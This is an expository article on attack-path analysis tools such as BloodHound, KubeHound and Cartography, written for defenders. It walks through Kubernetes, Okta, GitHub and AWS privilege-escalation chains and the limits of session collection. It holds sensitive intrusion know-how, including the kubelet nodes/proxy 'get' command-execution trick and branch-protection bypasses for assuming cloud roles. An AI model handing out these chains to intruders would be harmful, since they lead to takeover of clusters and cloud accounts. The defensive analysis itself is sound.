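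In 2022, Prisma Cloud's *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*, a study of popular distributions, managed services and add-ons, found privileged credentials on every machine in 62.5% of the platforms it reviewed. In half of the platforms, one container escape was enough to take over the cluster. These percentages fit a sample of eight (five and four platforms, respectively), so they are weak evidence about Kubernetes software in general. But the sample included the managed services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which many companies use. Unit 42 later reported that all the platforms had fixed the problem, one of them through an optional add-on, and warned that third-party software could bring it back. Yang et al. (2023) found that many third-party applications had excessive permissions, and that an attacker could combine permissions from different applications.

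Some permissions give access to the machines without a container escape. Someone allowed to create *persistent volumes*, which provide storage for pods, can create one that exposes the machine's own files to a pod. More surprisingly, the nodes/proxy permission gives access to the API of the *kubelet*, the program that starts containers on each machine. This API can read measurements and run commands in containers. Monitoring tools often have the "get" verb on nodes/proxy because they need the measurements, and "get" normally means read-only access.

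In January 2026, Helton, a security researcher, showed that this verb, "get", is also enough to run commands in any pod on a machine whose kubelet the attacker can reach over the network. The verb the kubelet checks for depends on the HTTP method of the request that opens the connection. Running a command should require "create", but a WebSocket connection always opens with a GET request, so the kubelet checks only for "get". Kubernetes' audit log records the permission check but not the command. In a quick search, Helton found 69 Helm charts (packages for installing software on Kubernetes) that mention this permission, although some use it only with optional settings.

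Kubernetes' security team replied that the behaviour was intended and that a second permission check would be brittle. Helton objects that the API server recently gained such a check for its own command-running permission. The team prefers to make nodes/proxy unnecessary for monitoring. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that version 1.36 had made narrower permissions generally available, including one for metrics only. The old permission still works, so upgrading a cluster doesn't remove any edges from the graph until someone also changes the monitoring tool's role. A graph tool whose rule requires "create" on nodes/proxy will miss edges.

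### Edges that admission policies remove

Kubernetes can deny requests that RBAC allows. Before the API server stores a new or changed object, *admission controllers* inspect it and can reject or alter it. Even if RBAC allows claims to create pods, an admission policy can restrict which kinds.

Kubernetes includes a controller that enforces one of several security standards in each namespace. If Finance enforced the strictest, called Restricted, claims could not create a privileged pod, so the graph should lose the edge from claims to the machine that would run the pod. The edge from claims to installer would remain, because the standard does not limit which service account a pod may use. The company could write its own policy to limit that choice, or move installer to another namespace. Moving it is probably safer, since a reviewer can confirm the result without understanding a custom policy.

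Cloud providers have written more specific policies. In Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, a networking component called aws-node ran on every machine and needed permission to update the cluster's records of its machines. An intruder with its token could mark the other machines as unsuitable for pods, so that Kubernetes would move a chosen pod onto the machine the intruder controlled. Unit 42 reports that EKS now uses an admission webhook, an outside program that the API server calls, to reject such markings from aws-node. RBAC still allows aws-node to update every machine's record, so a tool that reads only RBAC would draw an edge that no longer exists.

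Microsoft's AKS needed a different rule because its component has to mark the machine it runs on. The token identifies the pod as well as the service account, so the AKS webhook can reject attempts to change any other machine. Two pods with the same service account therefore have different authority. A correct graph would start these edges at the pods, since an edge from the shared service account would show each pod as having control over every machine.

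A removed edge can return if the intruder can change the policy. A label on Finance's namespace sets its security standard, and the Kubernetes guidance warns that anyone who can modify the namespace may be able to select a weaker standard. The approval setting on a certificate template has the same problem. Admission policies also don't apply to reads, so they can't stop someone who has permission to read a Secret. They don't apply to commands sent directly to a kubelet either, although a policy could reject new bindings that grant nodes/proxy.

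Attack-path tools have trouble representing admission webhooks because a webhook's rules are in a separate program. A collector can detect that the API server consults the webhook, but not which requests the webhook would reject. Datadog's announcement of *KubeHound* (2023) doesn't mention evaluating admission policies, so the tool's graph may contain some edges for steps that a webhook would block.

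### KubeHound and rule-based checkers

KubeHound reads the cluster's roles, bindings, pods and other objects from the API server or a saved copy. It stores them in a document database and adds details such as whether a pod shares the machine's list of processes. It also merges each role with the binding that grants it, because the binding determines whether the role applies to one namespace or the whole cluster. For each type of attack it covers, KubeHound then looks up the objects that meet the attack's conditions and writes the resulting edges to a graph database. According to Datadog, it can collect data from a cluster of 100,000 containers in under five minutes and build the graph in under 30.

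Datadog's announcement demonstrates path queries on a fictional cluster with 1,982 containers on 85 machines. A search for every path from a container to a role that controls the cluster returned 66,984. Counting containers with the same name only once reduced this to 771, so the first figure mostly reflects how many copies of each application were running. A search that started only from services reachable from outside the cluster returned 20 paths, few enough for a person to read, and the shortest took four steps.

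Defenders can also use the queries to estimate the effect of a repair. In a later query, 16 of 18 paths from outside used an identity that could fetch Secrets but not list them, so an attacker would have to guess their names. Preventing this guessing would remove nearly 90% of those 18 paths. Across all containers, preventing both guessing and listing reduced the paths from 64,964 to 56,281, about 13%. How much such a repair helps therefore depends heavily on where the defender expects an intruder to start.

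Rule-based checkers detect risky permissions but don't search for paths between them. Palo Alto Networks' *rbac-police* has more than 20 rules, each detecting identities that have the permissions for a particular attack. It evaluates service accounts, pods and machines, so it covers more than a review of individual roles would. In Finance, such rules could flag that claims can create pods and that installer can grant itself any role, but an analyst would have to notice that the first finding leads to the second.

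That is a disadvantage in a large cluster, but rules have advantages too. Each finding identifies a permission that someone could withdraw, and the report doesn't grow when an application runs in 50 copies. The company needs the paths because it usually can't fix every finding. For example, installer needs its powerful permissions, and the graph shows whether anyone who breaks into Claims could get them.

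Red Hat's article promotes kube-chainsaw, a tool by the article's author that is meant to combine the two approaches. The tool connects each workload to its service account, bindings and roles, and rates a risky role as more serious if its binding covers the whole cluster. It can do this from configuration files before anyone deploys them. However, the sample output lists three separate findings about one role and shows no path.

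### From a pod to a cloud role

A path from Claims can continue into AWS. Suppose the namespace Reports has a service account called monthly, which needs the AWS role Reporter to read the payroll files in Archive. EKS has two ways to provide such a role, both of which give the pod temporary AWS credentials:

- With *IRSA* (IAM roles for service accounts), the cluster signs a token that identifies the service account, and AWS checks it against the role's trust policy. The policy should name both the cluster and the service account. If it names only the cluster, every service account there can use the role.
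- With *Pod Identity*, an administrator creates a record in EKS, called an association, that pairs the service account with the role.

The company uses IRSA, and Reporter's trust policy correctly names monthly. An intruder in Claims can still reach the role:

| From | Reason for the edge | To | What would remove the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims pod | The pod holds a token for claims | claims | Remove the token, which would stop Claims from converting receipts |
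| claims | It can create pods in Finance | installer | Move installer to another namespace |
| installer | It can create cluster-wide bindings and bind any role | cluster-admin | Withdraw its right to bind cluster-admin |
| cluster-admin | It can create pods in Reports | monthly | Move the reports out of the cluster |
| monthly | Reporter trusts it through IRSA | Reporter | Remove monthly from the trust policy |

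The final step also works only if the AWS policies described in the last section allow it. The company can do little inside the cluster to block the fourth edge, because a cluster administrator could delete any admission policy that blocked it. The company should therefore assume that a cluster administrator can use every AWS role linked to any service account in the cluster.

If monthly were in Finance, claims could create a pod that ran as monthly and obtain Reporter without first becoming cluster-admin. When Datadog introduced KubeHound, its standard search ended only at critical assets, which were Kubernetes roles that could compromise the whole cluster. That search would not have reported the shorter path, even though Archive might be what the intruder wanted.

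Paths also lead from AWS into the cluster. According to SpecterOps, AWSHound has edges for principals that can create a Pod Identity association or an EKS access entry, which gives an AWS identity access to the cluster. Unit 42 investigated a mid-2025 intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange in which attackers used a developer's cloud session to place a pod in the production cluster. There they obtained the token of a powerful service account that managed deployments. With that account they read Secrets and moved back into the cloud, where they reached the exchange's financial systems and stole millions. Unit 42 also saw suspicious events that may have been token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025.

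No single collector described here would draw the whole path from Claims to Reporter. AWSHound infers IRSA edges from the cluster's details and the role's trust policy, but never contacts the Kubernetes API, so its graph has no pods, service accounts or RBAC permissions. IBM's collector reads these objects and permissions from the cluster, but IBM lists workload identity and cloud permissions as future work. BloodHound can load the output of both, but an analyst would still have to add the edge from monthly to Reporter.

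## Joining identity providers, SaaS applications and code platforms

The edge from monthly to Reporter was missing because it connects two systems and each collector reads only one. Most companies have many such connections. An *identity provider* such as Okta signs employees in to other applications. Jamf can run scripts on the Macs it manages. GitHub stores code and also runs it, often with permission to change the company's cloud. A graph of one platform leaves out its connections to other systems, although an attacker with a stolen account can often use them.

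Someone with no special rights in Okta may administer GitHub or AWS through it, and a graph of Okta alone would make that person look unimportant. Okta by itself looks fairly safe. SpecterOps' *Discovering Unexpected Okta Attack Paths with BloodHound* (2026), which introduces a collector called OktaHound, reports that attack paths inside Okta are surprisingly short. Okta groups cannot contain other groups, so nobody gains rights through a chain of memberships. Only a Super Administrator, Okta's most powerful role, may change a user, group or application that has an administrative role. Okta also has no equivalent of Group Policy.

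Attack paths can run between Okta and Active Directory in both directions. Okta synchronises accounts through an agent on a Windows server, and according to SpecterOps, Okta recommends putting the agent's service account in Domain Admins. If an organisation does this, its Okta administrators control the Windows domain. Conversely, an intruder who takes over a Windows account may reach whatever its owner can open through Okta.

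SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don't Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. Cynthia, an engineer, has broad access to her company's GitHub repositories because she maintains its infrastructure. She signs in to GitHub through Okta, which takes her account from Active Directory. In Active Directory, the group Domain Users has a path to her account, so almost any employee's account could lead to her repositories and to a key for the company's security monitoring. SpecterOps says that nothing in this chain is misconfigured, but that slightly understates the problem, because a path from Domain Users to an engineer's account is worth fixing whatever she can do in GitHub. Only the joined graph shows how urgent the fix is.

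### OpenGraph and its extensions

BloodHound can hold such paths because OpenGraph, a feature of version 8.0 (MSSP Alert, *SpecterOps Extends BloodHound to Uncover Hidden Identity Risks Across More Systems*), lets anyone load new kinds of node and edge from a file. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Edges* requires each edge to have a start, an end and a kind, such as Okta_ResetPassword, where the prefix identifies the platform. An *extension* supplies a schema that defines a platform's node and edge kinds and marks each edge kind as traversable or not.

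During each analysis, BloodHound deletes and regenerates the edges it derives itself, so any that the file contains, such as AdminTo, would disappear. The file has to supply the supporting facts, in this case that a user belongs to a local group on a particular machine. Composite edges for a new platform can be computed before the upload, as GitHub's collector does.

SpecterOps announced extensions for Okta, GitHub and Jamf in March 2026, all in early access. By July it had added AWS and Microsoft's identities for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026).

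The Okta extension includes some unexpected edges. For example, a Read-Only Administrator can read the client secret (in effect, the password) of a service application. If that application has the Super Administrator role, the read-only account can log in as the application and change anything. SpecterOps reported this to Okta, which replied that the behaviour was intentional.

Version 1.4.0 of SpecterOps' GitHub schema has roughly 150 kinds of edge, only about a fifth of them traversable. Most of the others record minor rights, such as labelling an issue. With the Jamf extension, a path can continue from an Okta user to that user's Jamf account, and from there perhaps to a fleet of laptops and everyone logged in to them.

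Other developers have written collectors. NetSPI's *ADPathFinder*, which introduces a tool for searching combined graphs, shows a path from an ordinary Windows user through two database servers to the system that manages a company's computers. Drawing this path required data from three collectors.

### Matching accounts and credentials

Tomas, a developer at Omar's company, has an Okta account and a GitHub account. To draw an edge between them, a collector has to establish that both are his. OpenGraph can find the node at each end of an edge by its unique identifier or by an exact match on properties such as a username. It can also match by name, but SpecterOps plans to remove that method. SpecterOps recommends identifiers because they are faster, but their accuracy is a better reason to use them.

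Robbins lists usernames, e-mail addresses and hostnames as bad identifiers. BloodHound once identified groups by names in the form of e-mail addresses, which turned out not to be unique. Robbins also recommends identifiers that are static and predictable. Two collectors that describe the same object separately must produce the same identifier, or the graph will contain two unconnected nodes for it.

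The GitHub extension matches users through account records rather than inferring matches from names. Many companies use a protocol called SCIM to create and update employees' accounts in other applications. SpecterOps' *GH_SyncedTo* describes an edge, based on these records, that connects a user in an identity provider (Okta, Entra or PingOne) to the matching GitHub user.

A wrong match creates false paths. If a collector matched people by e-mail address, and a trainee had been given a former employee's old address, the graph might connect the trainee's Okta account to the former employee's GitHub account. If 300 accounts can take over the trainee's Okta account, and the GitHub account leads to 40 important resources, this error could produce 12,000 false pairs of starting point and target.

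A missing match removes paths from the graph, which is harder to notice than a false path because a reviewer has nothing to investigate. If GitHub has Tomas's middle initial in his address and Okta doesn't, an exact comparison fails, and every path that depended on the link disappears. The same happens if nobody collects data from the second platform. SpecterOps notes that the GitHub or Jamf collector must supply the node at the far end of an Okta sign-on link.

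Even a correct match between accounts may not justify a traversable edge. SpecterOps' *GH_MapsToUser* and *Okta_UserSync* both describe edges that record linked accounts without treating the link as an attack path. A thief with one account can use the link to reach the other only if the second system accepts something from the first, such as a login or a new password. SpecterOps' *Okta_OutboundSSO* therefore marks the sign-on edge from Okta to GitHub as traversable, but that login doesn't let a thief with Tomas's GitHub account into Okta.

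Credentials also need to be matched to the accounts they unlock. GitHub scans code for leaked secrets and raises alerts. If a leaked secret is a working GitHub token, the extension connects the alert to the token's owner, because anyone who can read the alert can act as that person. Secrets stored in GitHub deliberately are harder to match because the collector can read their names but not their values. No traversable edge in version 1.4.0 appears to lead from a stored secret to the account it unlocks.

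That gap matters for an intrusion that Google Cloud reported in 2026 and that SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) retells. Attackers who controlled a GitHub account extracted a service account's token from a stored secret. They used the service account to obtain an AWS role and enter the victim's production cloud. SpecterOps presents this as the kind of path its collector should reveal. Judging by the schema, an analyst might first have to add the edge from the secret to the service account.

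### Edges that work in sequence

Besides unique identifiers, Robbins requires new kinds to have unused names and edges to form paths of more than one step. The last is the hardest to meet, because two edges can each be accurate and still form a false path.

In his example, Bob has an Entra role that applies to the whole *tenant* (a company's Entra directory), which contains an application's identity. A path from Bob through the tenant to the application suggests that he controls it, but his role might only let him read reports. Robbins therefore makes the edges for the role assignment non-traversable. Post-processing adds a direct edge from Bob to the application only if the role would let him add a credential to it. The graph thus records the outcome of Entra's access decision but not the steps Entra took to reach it.

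The same applies to GH_CanAccess, SpecterOps' non-traversable edge from an access token, an installed app or a deploy key (a key for one repository) to whatever the credential covers. Some repositories can assume cloud roles, but using the role requires the ability to run a workflow there. If GH_CanAccess were traversable, a token that could only read such a repository would appear to control its cloud role. Because the edge is non-traversable, however, the graph also shows no path onward from a stolen deploy key with write access, which may be dangerous. A separate traversable edge for credentials that can write would fix this.

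Robbins allows a model to ignore conditions that are possible but rare. BloodHound leaves deny entries out of its Active Directory model because its developers almost never encountered them. He insists that such choices should come from careful study of real networks. Leaving out deny entries would not work for AWS, where they are an ordinary way to limit accounts.

### From a password reset to a cloud role

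Omar's help desk also handles Okta, where it has the Help Desk Administrator role over all developers. Tomas maintains a GitHub repository called payroll-reports, which contains the code for the five Lambda functions that run as Reporter. The repository also contains a *workflow*, a file that specifies what GitHub runs and when. The workflow publishes each new version of the code through an AWS role called Publisher.

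The workflow doesn't need a stored AWS password. As with IRSA, it presents a signed token, which AWS checks against the role's trust policy. GitHub issues this *federated token* for each job, and its *claims* state facts such as the repository and branch. An intruder who has taken over Omar's account can follow this path:

| From | Reason for the edge | To | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
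| Omar | He can reset developers' passwords and second factors | Tomas's Okta account | A role scope that excludes Tomas |
| Tomas's Okta account | GitHub accepts logins through Okta | Tomas's GitHub account | A separate GitHub login |
| Tomas's GitHub account | He can add or edit a workflow | A branch of payroll-reports | Branch protection |
| The branch | Publisher trusts tokens from it | Publisher | A trust policy that rejects the token's claims |
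| Publisher | It can replace the functions' code | Reporter | Withdrawing that permission |

Okta asks every user for a second factor by default, so a new password alone wouldn't be enough for the first step. SpecterOps' *Okta_HelpDeskAdmin* describes a built-in role that can reset both the password and the second factor. A custom role may have only one of these permissions, yet SpecterOps' *Okta_ResetPassword* and its page on resetting factors each describe a traversable edge. Where Okta enforces second factors, a composite edge that requires both permissions would be more accurate. Okta's special protection for administrators doesn't cover Tomas, because he has no administrative role in Okta, whatever his access in AWS.

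The second edge depends on the kind of GitHub account. Omar's company uses managed accounts, which employees can sign in to only through the identity provider. Other companies let employees use personal GitHub accounts and also require an Okta login. If Omar's company did this, an intruder would also need Tomas's GitHub login, and the edge would be false.

**Branch protection.** The branches Tomas can change depend on protection rules as well as his permission to write to the repository. SpecterOps' *Computed Edges* describes two gates. The merge gate requires a colleague's review or locks the branch, and the push gate limits who may send changes to it. The collector draws a traversable edge to an existing branch only if an account can pass both. Someone who is allowed to bypass reviews can still be blocked by the push gate, so permission to bypass either gate is non-traversable by itself.

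SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls* reports tests of these rules on live repositories. Required reviews stopped a writer from pushing directly to the main branch, but not from creating a new branch with a workflow in it, which GitHub then ran. The only branch protection that prevented this was a rule for all branch names that both restricted pushes and blocked new branches. GitHub silently discards the block on new branches if the push restriction is off. Repository administrators can bypass even this rule. GitHub's option to enforce protections on administrators affects only the merge gate.

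**Token claims.** WorkOS, a vendor of login software, describes the trust policy's check as a string comparison. What Tomas's account has to do depends on which string the policy accepts:

| Publisher trusts tokens from | Protection that matters |
|---|---|
| Any branch of payroll-reports | Limits on pushing to every branch and on creating new ones |
| The main branch only | Reviews, push restrictions or a lock on main |
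| A named deployment environment | Reviewers and branch limits for that environment |

If the policy accepts any branch, the intruder can use a new one and avoid the required reviews on main. ScrambleID's *GitHub Actions OIDC Federation Across Clouds* gives an example policy that accepts only main and so would reject a token from the new branch. That policy protects Publisher only if Tomas can't push to main without a review. The cloud team controls the trust policy and the repository's administrators control the reviews, so each team could wrongly assume that its own setting was enough.

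In GitHub, an *environment* is a named deployment target, such as "production", with its own rules. According to the schema, some people who can edit a workflow can create an environment by naming one that doesn't exist. If Publisher trusted an environment that nobody had set up, the intruder could probably create it without any reviewers.

The graph can represent these differences because the edge to a cloud role can start at a repository, a branch or an environment, according to SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity*. Someone who can create a branch can use an edge that starts at the repository, but using one that starts at main requires write access to main. If the collector started every edge to a cloud role at the repository, the graph would show Tomas reaching Publisher even when the trust policy and the review rule together prevented it.

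AWSHound can supply the last edge in the path, a write-then-execute edge. The GitHub edge must end at the same Publisher node that AWSHound creates, or the path will stop one step before Reporter and the payroll files in Archive.

### Cartography

Cartography, an open-source inventory tool that began at Lyft, also combines data from AWS, Okta, GitHub and other services in one graph. Its edges mostly record facts such as which account contains a role or which group a user belongs to. It computes some AWS permissions but generally doesn't determine whether a relationship would let an attacker take anything over. A search that followed every edge would therefore return many accurate connections that an attacker couldn't use.

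To find Omar's path in Cartography, an analyst would have to write the conditions in the table as queries, including the two gates and the comparison of claims. That is a lot of work for a question BloodHound is designed to answer. Cartography is better suited to questions such as which repositories a departing employee owns or which cloud accounts have no known owner. BloodHound also keeps plain facts, as non-traversable edges, so the tools differ in practice mostly in who maintains the rules about abuse. SpecterOps maintains them for BloodHound's extensions, while a company that uses Cartography has to write most of them itself.

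## Missing edges, old snapshots and false paths

Every path in these graphs rests on records that a collector read at a particular time, and on somebody's judgement about what those records let an attacker do. Either can be wrong. A missing edge hides a takeover that would work, and a false path shows one that would not. Most errors of both kinds have one of four causes:

| Cause | Usual error | Example |
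|---|---|---|
| The tool has no edge for the technique | Missing edge | Attacks on certificate services, before BloodHound covered them |
| The collector could not read the data | Missing edge | W12 refuses to list its logged-in users |
| The data has changed since collection | Either | Dana logs in to PAY1 just after the collector finishes, or logs out just before someone reads the graph |
| The tool's conditions for an edge are looser than the system's | False path | BloodHound shows direct access to a Citrix machine that would turn the user away |

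A graph can show false paths if the tool doesn't read a restriction, such as an AWS service control policy. It can also miss real paths if the tool's conditions are too strict, like a rule that requires the "create" verb on nodes/proxy when "get" is enough. SpecterOps' *BloodHound 6.0 Release* (2024) describes fixes for both missing and false edges. BloodHound added Remote Desktop edges that start at computers and made its conditions for two certificate attacks more accurate.

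### Why "no path found" is weak evidence

If a graph contains 95% of the real edges and the omissions are independent, a real five-step path appears in full only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). By the same arithmetic, if 95% of the edges in the graph work, 77% of its five-step paths work.

The two errors are equally common in this example, but only false paths are easy to discover. An administrator can check each edge of a displayed path, or hire a red team to follow it. If the team succeeds, the path was real on that day. Nobody can test a path that the graph doesn't contain, yet "no path found" implies that no such path exists, even through techniques the tool's developers have never heard of. In practice, omissions also aren't independent, because a tool that doesn't model a technique lacks every edge of that kind, which could remove hundreds of paths at once.

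A search can also come back empty because of how someone wrote it. A BloodHound query limited to three steps, for example, will miss a path of four. According to SpecterOps, an unlimited search that exhausts its budget returns an error instead of partial results, which is safer because users could mistake partial results for complete ones. But a query that names an unknown kind of edge simply matches nothing, so a spelling mistake can make a network look secure.

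### Finding out who is logged in

Session edges are among the hardest to collect. SharpHound, BloodHound's collector for Active Directory, has three ways to find them, which Compass Security tested on several versions of Windows.

NetWkstaUserEnum is a Windows function that lists the accounts logged in to a machine, including those that run services and scheduled tasks. If SharpHound calls it on W12, the results include Ines. Compass Security considers it the most reliable of the three, but only administrators of the machine and members of a few operator groups can use it.

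NetSessionEnum instead returns the users who have network connections to a machine and the addresses they are connecting from. If SharpHound calls it on a file server, the result may show that Ines is connected from a certain address. SharpHound then looks up the address, finds that it belongs to W12, and records a session edge from W12 to Ines without querying W12. The method misses anyone who has no connection to a queried machine at that moment. File servers and domain controllers are the best machines to query because so many users connect to them.

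The last method uses the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. While a user is logged in, the registry contains an entry labelled with that user's identifier. Compass Security found that on every Windows version it tested, anyone can list these entries but not read their contents. Listing them requires the Remote Registry service, which is disabled by default on workstations. On servers, the service stops after ten idle minutes but starts again when a request arrives.

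| Method | Who can use it by default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NetWkstaUserEnum | Administrators and some operators | Returns nothing to anyone else |
| NetSessionEnum | Any domain user on older versions of Windows, and only administrators and some operators on newer ones | Misses users with no connection at that moment |
| Remote Registry | Any domain user, but normally only on servers | Can include users who have logged out |

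NetSessionEnum used to work for every domain user. In Compass Security's tests, with updates up to October 2021, Windows 10 versions 1607 and 1703 accepted remote calls from ordinary users, but version 1709 and later refused them. Server 2016 accepted them, while Server 2019 and 2022 did not. Security updates did not change these results, so any domain user may still be able to list who is connected to a fully patched Server 2016 file server, and from which computers.

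Remote Registry sometimes also shows sessions that have ended. After a scheduled task finishes, the entry for the task's account can stay in the registry. Compass Security could not determine why. The resulting session edge is out of date but may not be very misleading, since the server still has the task's password on disk.

Suppose W12 and PAY1 run recent versions of Windows and the company's file server runs Server 2016. A collector with an ordinary account could find Dana through PAY1's registry, but would find Ines only if she was connected to the file server at the time. With administrator rights everywhere, it would find both. Defenders should therefore collect with those rights if they can. An intruder starts with less, but anyone who takes over W12 can see that Ines is logged in there. The drawback is that the collector's account then administers every machine, which makes it a critical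 asset.

The same problem affects AdminTo edges. Since version 1607 of Windows 10 and Server 2016, only an administrator can read a machine's local groups remotely. Without that access, SharpHound must infer the groups from Group Policy, a method that Compass Security rates as incomplete. If someone added Omar to W12's administrators by hand, his edge to W12 could be missing too.

Repeated collection fills some of these gaps. If Ines is connected to the file server 10% of the time, one query has a 10% chance of finding her, and 20 queries at unrelated times have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). But more queries won't find her if the file server rejects them or she never uses it.

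### How long to keep an edge

Anyone who combines several collections has to decide when to remove old edges. By default, BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version, deletes a session edge if the session hasn't appeared in any collection for three days, according to SpecterOps' *Data retention*. If Dana's session on PAY1 is missing from a new collection, the edge isn't deleted right away, because SpecterOps treats session edges as evidence of habits rather than a list of who is currently logged in.

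BloodHound keeps other data for seven days by default. It updates the graph immediately if a collection shows that someone has left a group, but if a collection fails to find an account, BloodHound keeps the account for now, since the collector may have had a fault or been reading a different domain. Active Directory's recycle bin holds deleted accounts for 180 days by default, and BloodHound's seven days begin only after that, so an account can remain in the graph for 187 days after its deletion.

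Three days is short for a login like Dana's, which happens on about one working day in 20. Even if the collector records every login, her edge will be in the graph only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³, ignoring weekends). Keeping the edge for 20 working days would raise that to 64%, the same as the chance that an intruder who waits on PAY1 for that long will be there when she logs in.

With a longer period, more edges remain in the graph after the habits that produced them have ended. If Dana moves to another team and never uses PAY1 again, her edge will stay for a month, and someone may spend an afternoon investigating it needlessly. That seems acceptable for a domain administrator, whose habits are worth checking anyway, but less so for thousands of ordinary employees. SpecterOps describes a single period for all session edges, which would cover both groups.

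### Paths that exist only over time

In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis mainly about how to block attack paths, Ngo (2026) studies graphs that change during an attack. Ngo considers sessions the main reason the graph changes, although they made up only 4,039 of 1,151,962 edges (about 0.35%) in a snapshot of one university's network from an afternoon in October 2021.

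Ngo had 102 days of login records from an unnamed organisation with 270 users and 338 computers. The records contain 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 distinct user-computer pairs, so each pair appeared about 14 times on average. This supports SpecterOps' view that sessions reflect habits. However, new pairs kept appearing throughout the period, with a burst in about the sixth week, so collecting sessions only at the start would have missed some of them.

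Sessions also tended to follow the working day. A typical employee's session lasted about eight hours, and there were more sessions during working hours. About 64% of session edges came and went in a pattern that correlated strongly with that of at least one other edge. A collector that runs every night will therefore keep missing the same people, so the 88% calculated earlier is too optimistic for any schedule that repeats at the same hour.

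More frequent snapshots would still not capture every path, because an attacker can use edges that never exist at the same time. Ngo represents this by recording when each edge exists, and counts a path only if an attacker could follow its edges in order, waiting at any node for the next one to appear. Consider the path from W12 through Ines to PAY1 and Dana, and suppose that Ines and Dana each log in on only one day:

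| Logins | Snapshot on either day | Graph that keeps sessions for three days | What an intruder on W12 can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines on Monday, Dana on Tuesday | No path to Dana | Path to Dana | Use Ines's account to take over PAY1 on Monday, then wait there for Dana |
| Dana on Monday, Ines on Tuesday | No path to Dana | Path to Dana | Take over PAY1 on Tuesday, after Dana has left |

The single snapshot gets the first row wrong, and the three-day graph gets the second wrong. Longer paths make the errors from retained edges worse. If a path needs three short sessions, and each occurs once at a random time, an intruder can follow it in only one of the six possible orders. Most sessions recur, though, so the intruder can usually wait for the next one. Keeping old sessions in the graph therefore causes errors more often about how soon an attack could succeed than about whether it could.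 Timing errors still matter to a team that has just found an intruder and needs to know how many hours it has to respond.

Ngo also measured what happens when defenders use a single snapshot to decide where to place decoys, machines that give an intruder away. In the simulated network, each session edge was present half the time. Against attackers who could recognise and avoid decoys, a placement based on one snapshot left about 97% of starting points with a path to domain administration. Placements based on 50 or more snapshots lowered this to 89%, about the best possible with that number of decoys. The difference is modest, though Ngo describes the single-snapshot plan as performing poorly.

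Another experiment used the real login records, with ten decoys placed using roughly the first 250 hours of data. Attackers succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, but noticeably more often during the burst of new pairs. Ngo had randomly assigned the real users and computers to places in a synthetic network, so the experiment preserves when people log in but not the link between a person's job and the machines they use, which is what makes Dana's logins dangerous.

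### Edges that may not work

BloodHound's CanRDP edge runs from a principal to a machine that the principal can log in to through Remote Desktop. It is a composite edge. According to SpecterOps' *CanRDP*, the principal must both belong to the machine's Remote Desktop Users group and have the right to log in remotely. The right alone is of no use to an attacker, according to SpecterOps' *RemoteInteractiveLogonRight*.

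Machines that run Citrix's remote desktop software add another condition. Citrix's support article *CVAD* explains that the software creates a local group called Direct Access Users, and users who are neither members nor administrators lose direct Remote Desktop access. BloodHound did not account for this group, so it drew edges for people who could not connect directly. Since version 6.0, an optional setting has required group membership for CanRDP, except for administrators.

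SpecterOps calls the old results "perceived false positives", and "perceived" is apt because some of them may reflect real access. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Configuration* notes that the group controls connections that bypass Citrix's system for assigning desktops. An employee outside the group, or an intruder with that employee's password, may still be able to open a desktop on the same machine through Citrix. The new setting makes CanRDP accurate about Remote Desktop, but it may also remove the only edge that represented this access.

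CanRDP has a more general weakness. SpecterOps notes that the edge "does not guarantee privileged execution". An ordinary user who connects to PAY1 usually can't extract Dana's credentials from its memory, because that takes administrator rights. But SpecterOps classes CanRDP as traversable, so a search will join it to the session edge from PAY1 to Dana and report a path. To follow that path, the user would first have to become an administrator of PAY1, perhaps through a flaw in Windows. CanRDP therefore often doesn't meet SpecterOps' own definition of a traversable edge.

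MSSQLHound, which collects data from Microsoft's SQL Server databases, labels such uncertainty. Its package documentation, *bloodhound* (2026), lists six kinds of edge that represent possible but not guaranteed attack paths. One connects a database login to a Windows account whose password the server has stored, though the password may have changed since. Another connects two database servers if one can send queries to the other. The control this gives depends on the account the queries run under, and links that use an administrator's account have a separate edge that is not among the six. Path searches follow all six kinds by default, but an analyst can switch them off.

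### Leaving uncertain edges out or keeping them in

Suppose a graph has 100 uncertain edges, of which 30 would work. Leaving them all out misses those 30, while keeping them all adds 70 edges that don't work, each of which may appear in many false paths. AWSHound makes the second choice when it keeps an edge whose conditions it cannot evaluate.

Whether to keep uncertain edges in the graph depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who has to certify that no contractor can reach the payroll file should keep them, because leaving out even one that works could produce a false assurance. One who is choosing what to repair this week might leave them out at first, because every false path takes time to investigate, and administrators who have chased several will start to ignore the reports.

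If the tool labels its uncertain edges, an analyst can run the search with and without them. Any path that appears without them is worth repairing. If a path appears only when they are included, it is worth testing, which may be as simple as checking whether a stored password still works. If no path appears even with the uncertain edges, the result comes closest to the reliable "no" of Miller and Shapiro's conservative bound, although it still covers only the techniques the tool models and the data it collected.

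### A test against real attackers

Predictions like these can be judged by their *precision* (the share of predicted takeovers that work) and *recall* (the share of workable takeovers that the tool predicted). The comparisons on deliberately vulnerable AWS accounts measured recall, but only for a list of known mistakes. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) let attackers choose their own routes. They believed theirs was the first test of an attack-graph tool against observed attacks.

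Sommestad and Sandström used MulVAL, the Datalog analyser, to predict which of 199 machines an attacker could take over in the networks of eight fictitious organisations. They gave it the layout of the networks and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner. A team of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and a team of specialists from the Swedish armed forces spent two days attacking the networks with publicly available tools and reported which machines they had compromised.

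MulVAL's predictions were worse than random guessing. The teams compromised 29% of the machines it had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible. Its precision was therefore below 10%.

The test design partly explains the low precision. The teams had only two days to search for hidden keys and no reason to attack every machine, so a machine they left alone might still have been vulnerable. This does not explain the 29%, since each of those machines is a proven case of a missing path. However, the conditions favoured the attackers, because the software was more out of date than in a typical company and the simulated employees opened every attachment and clicked every link they received.

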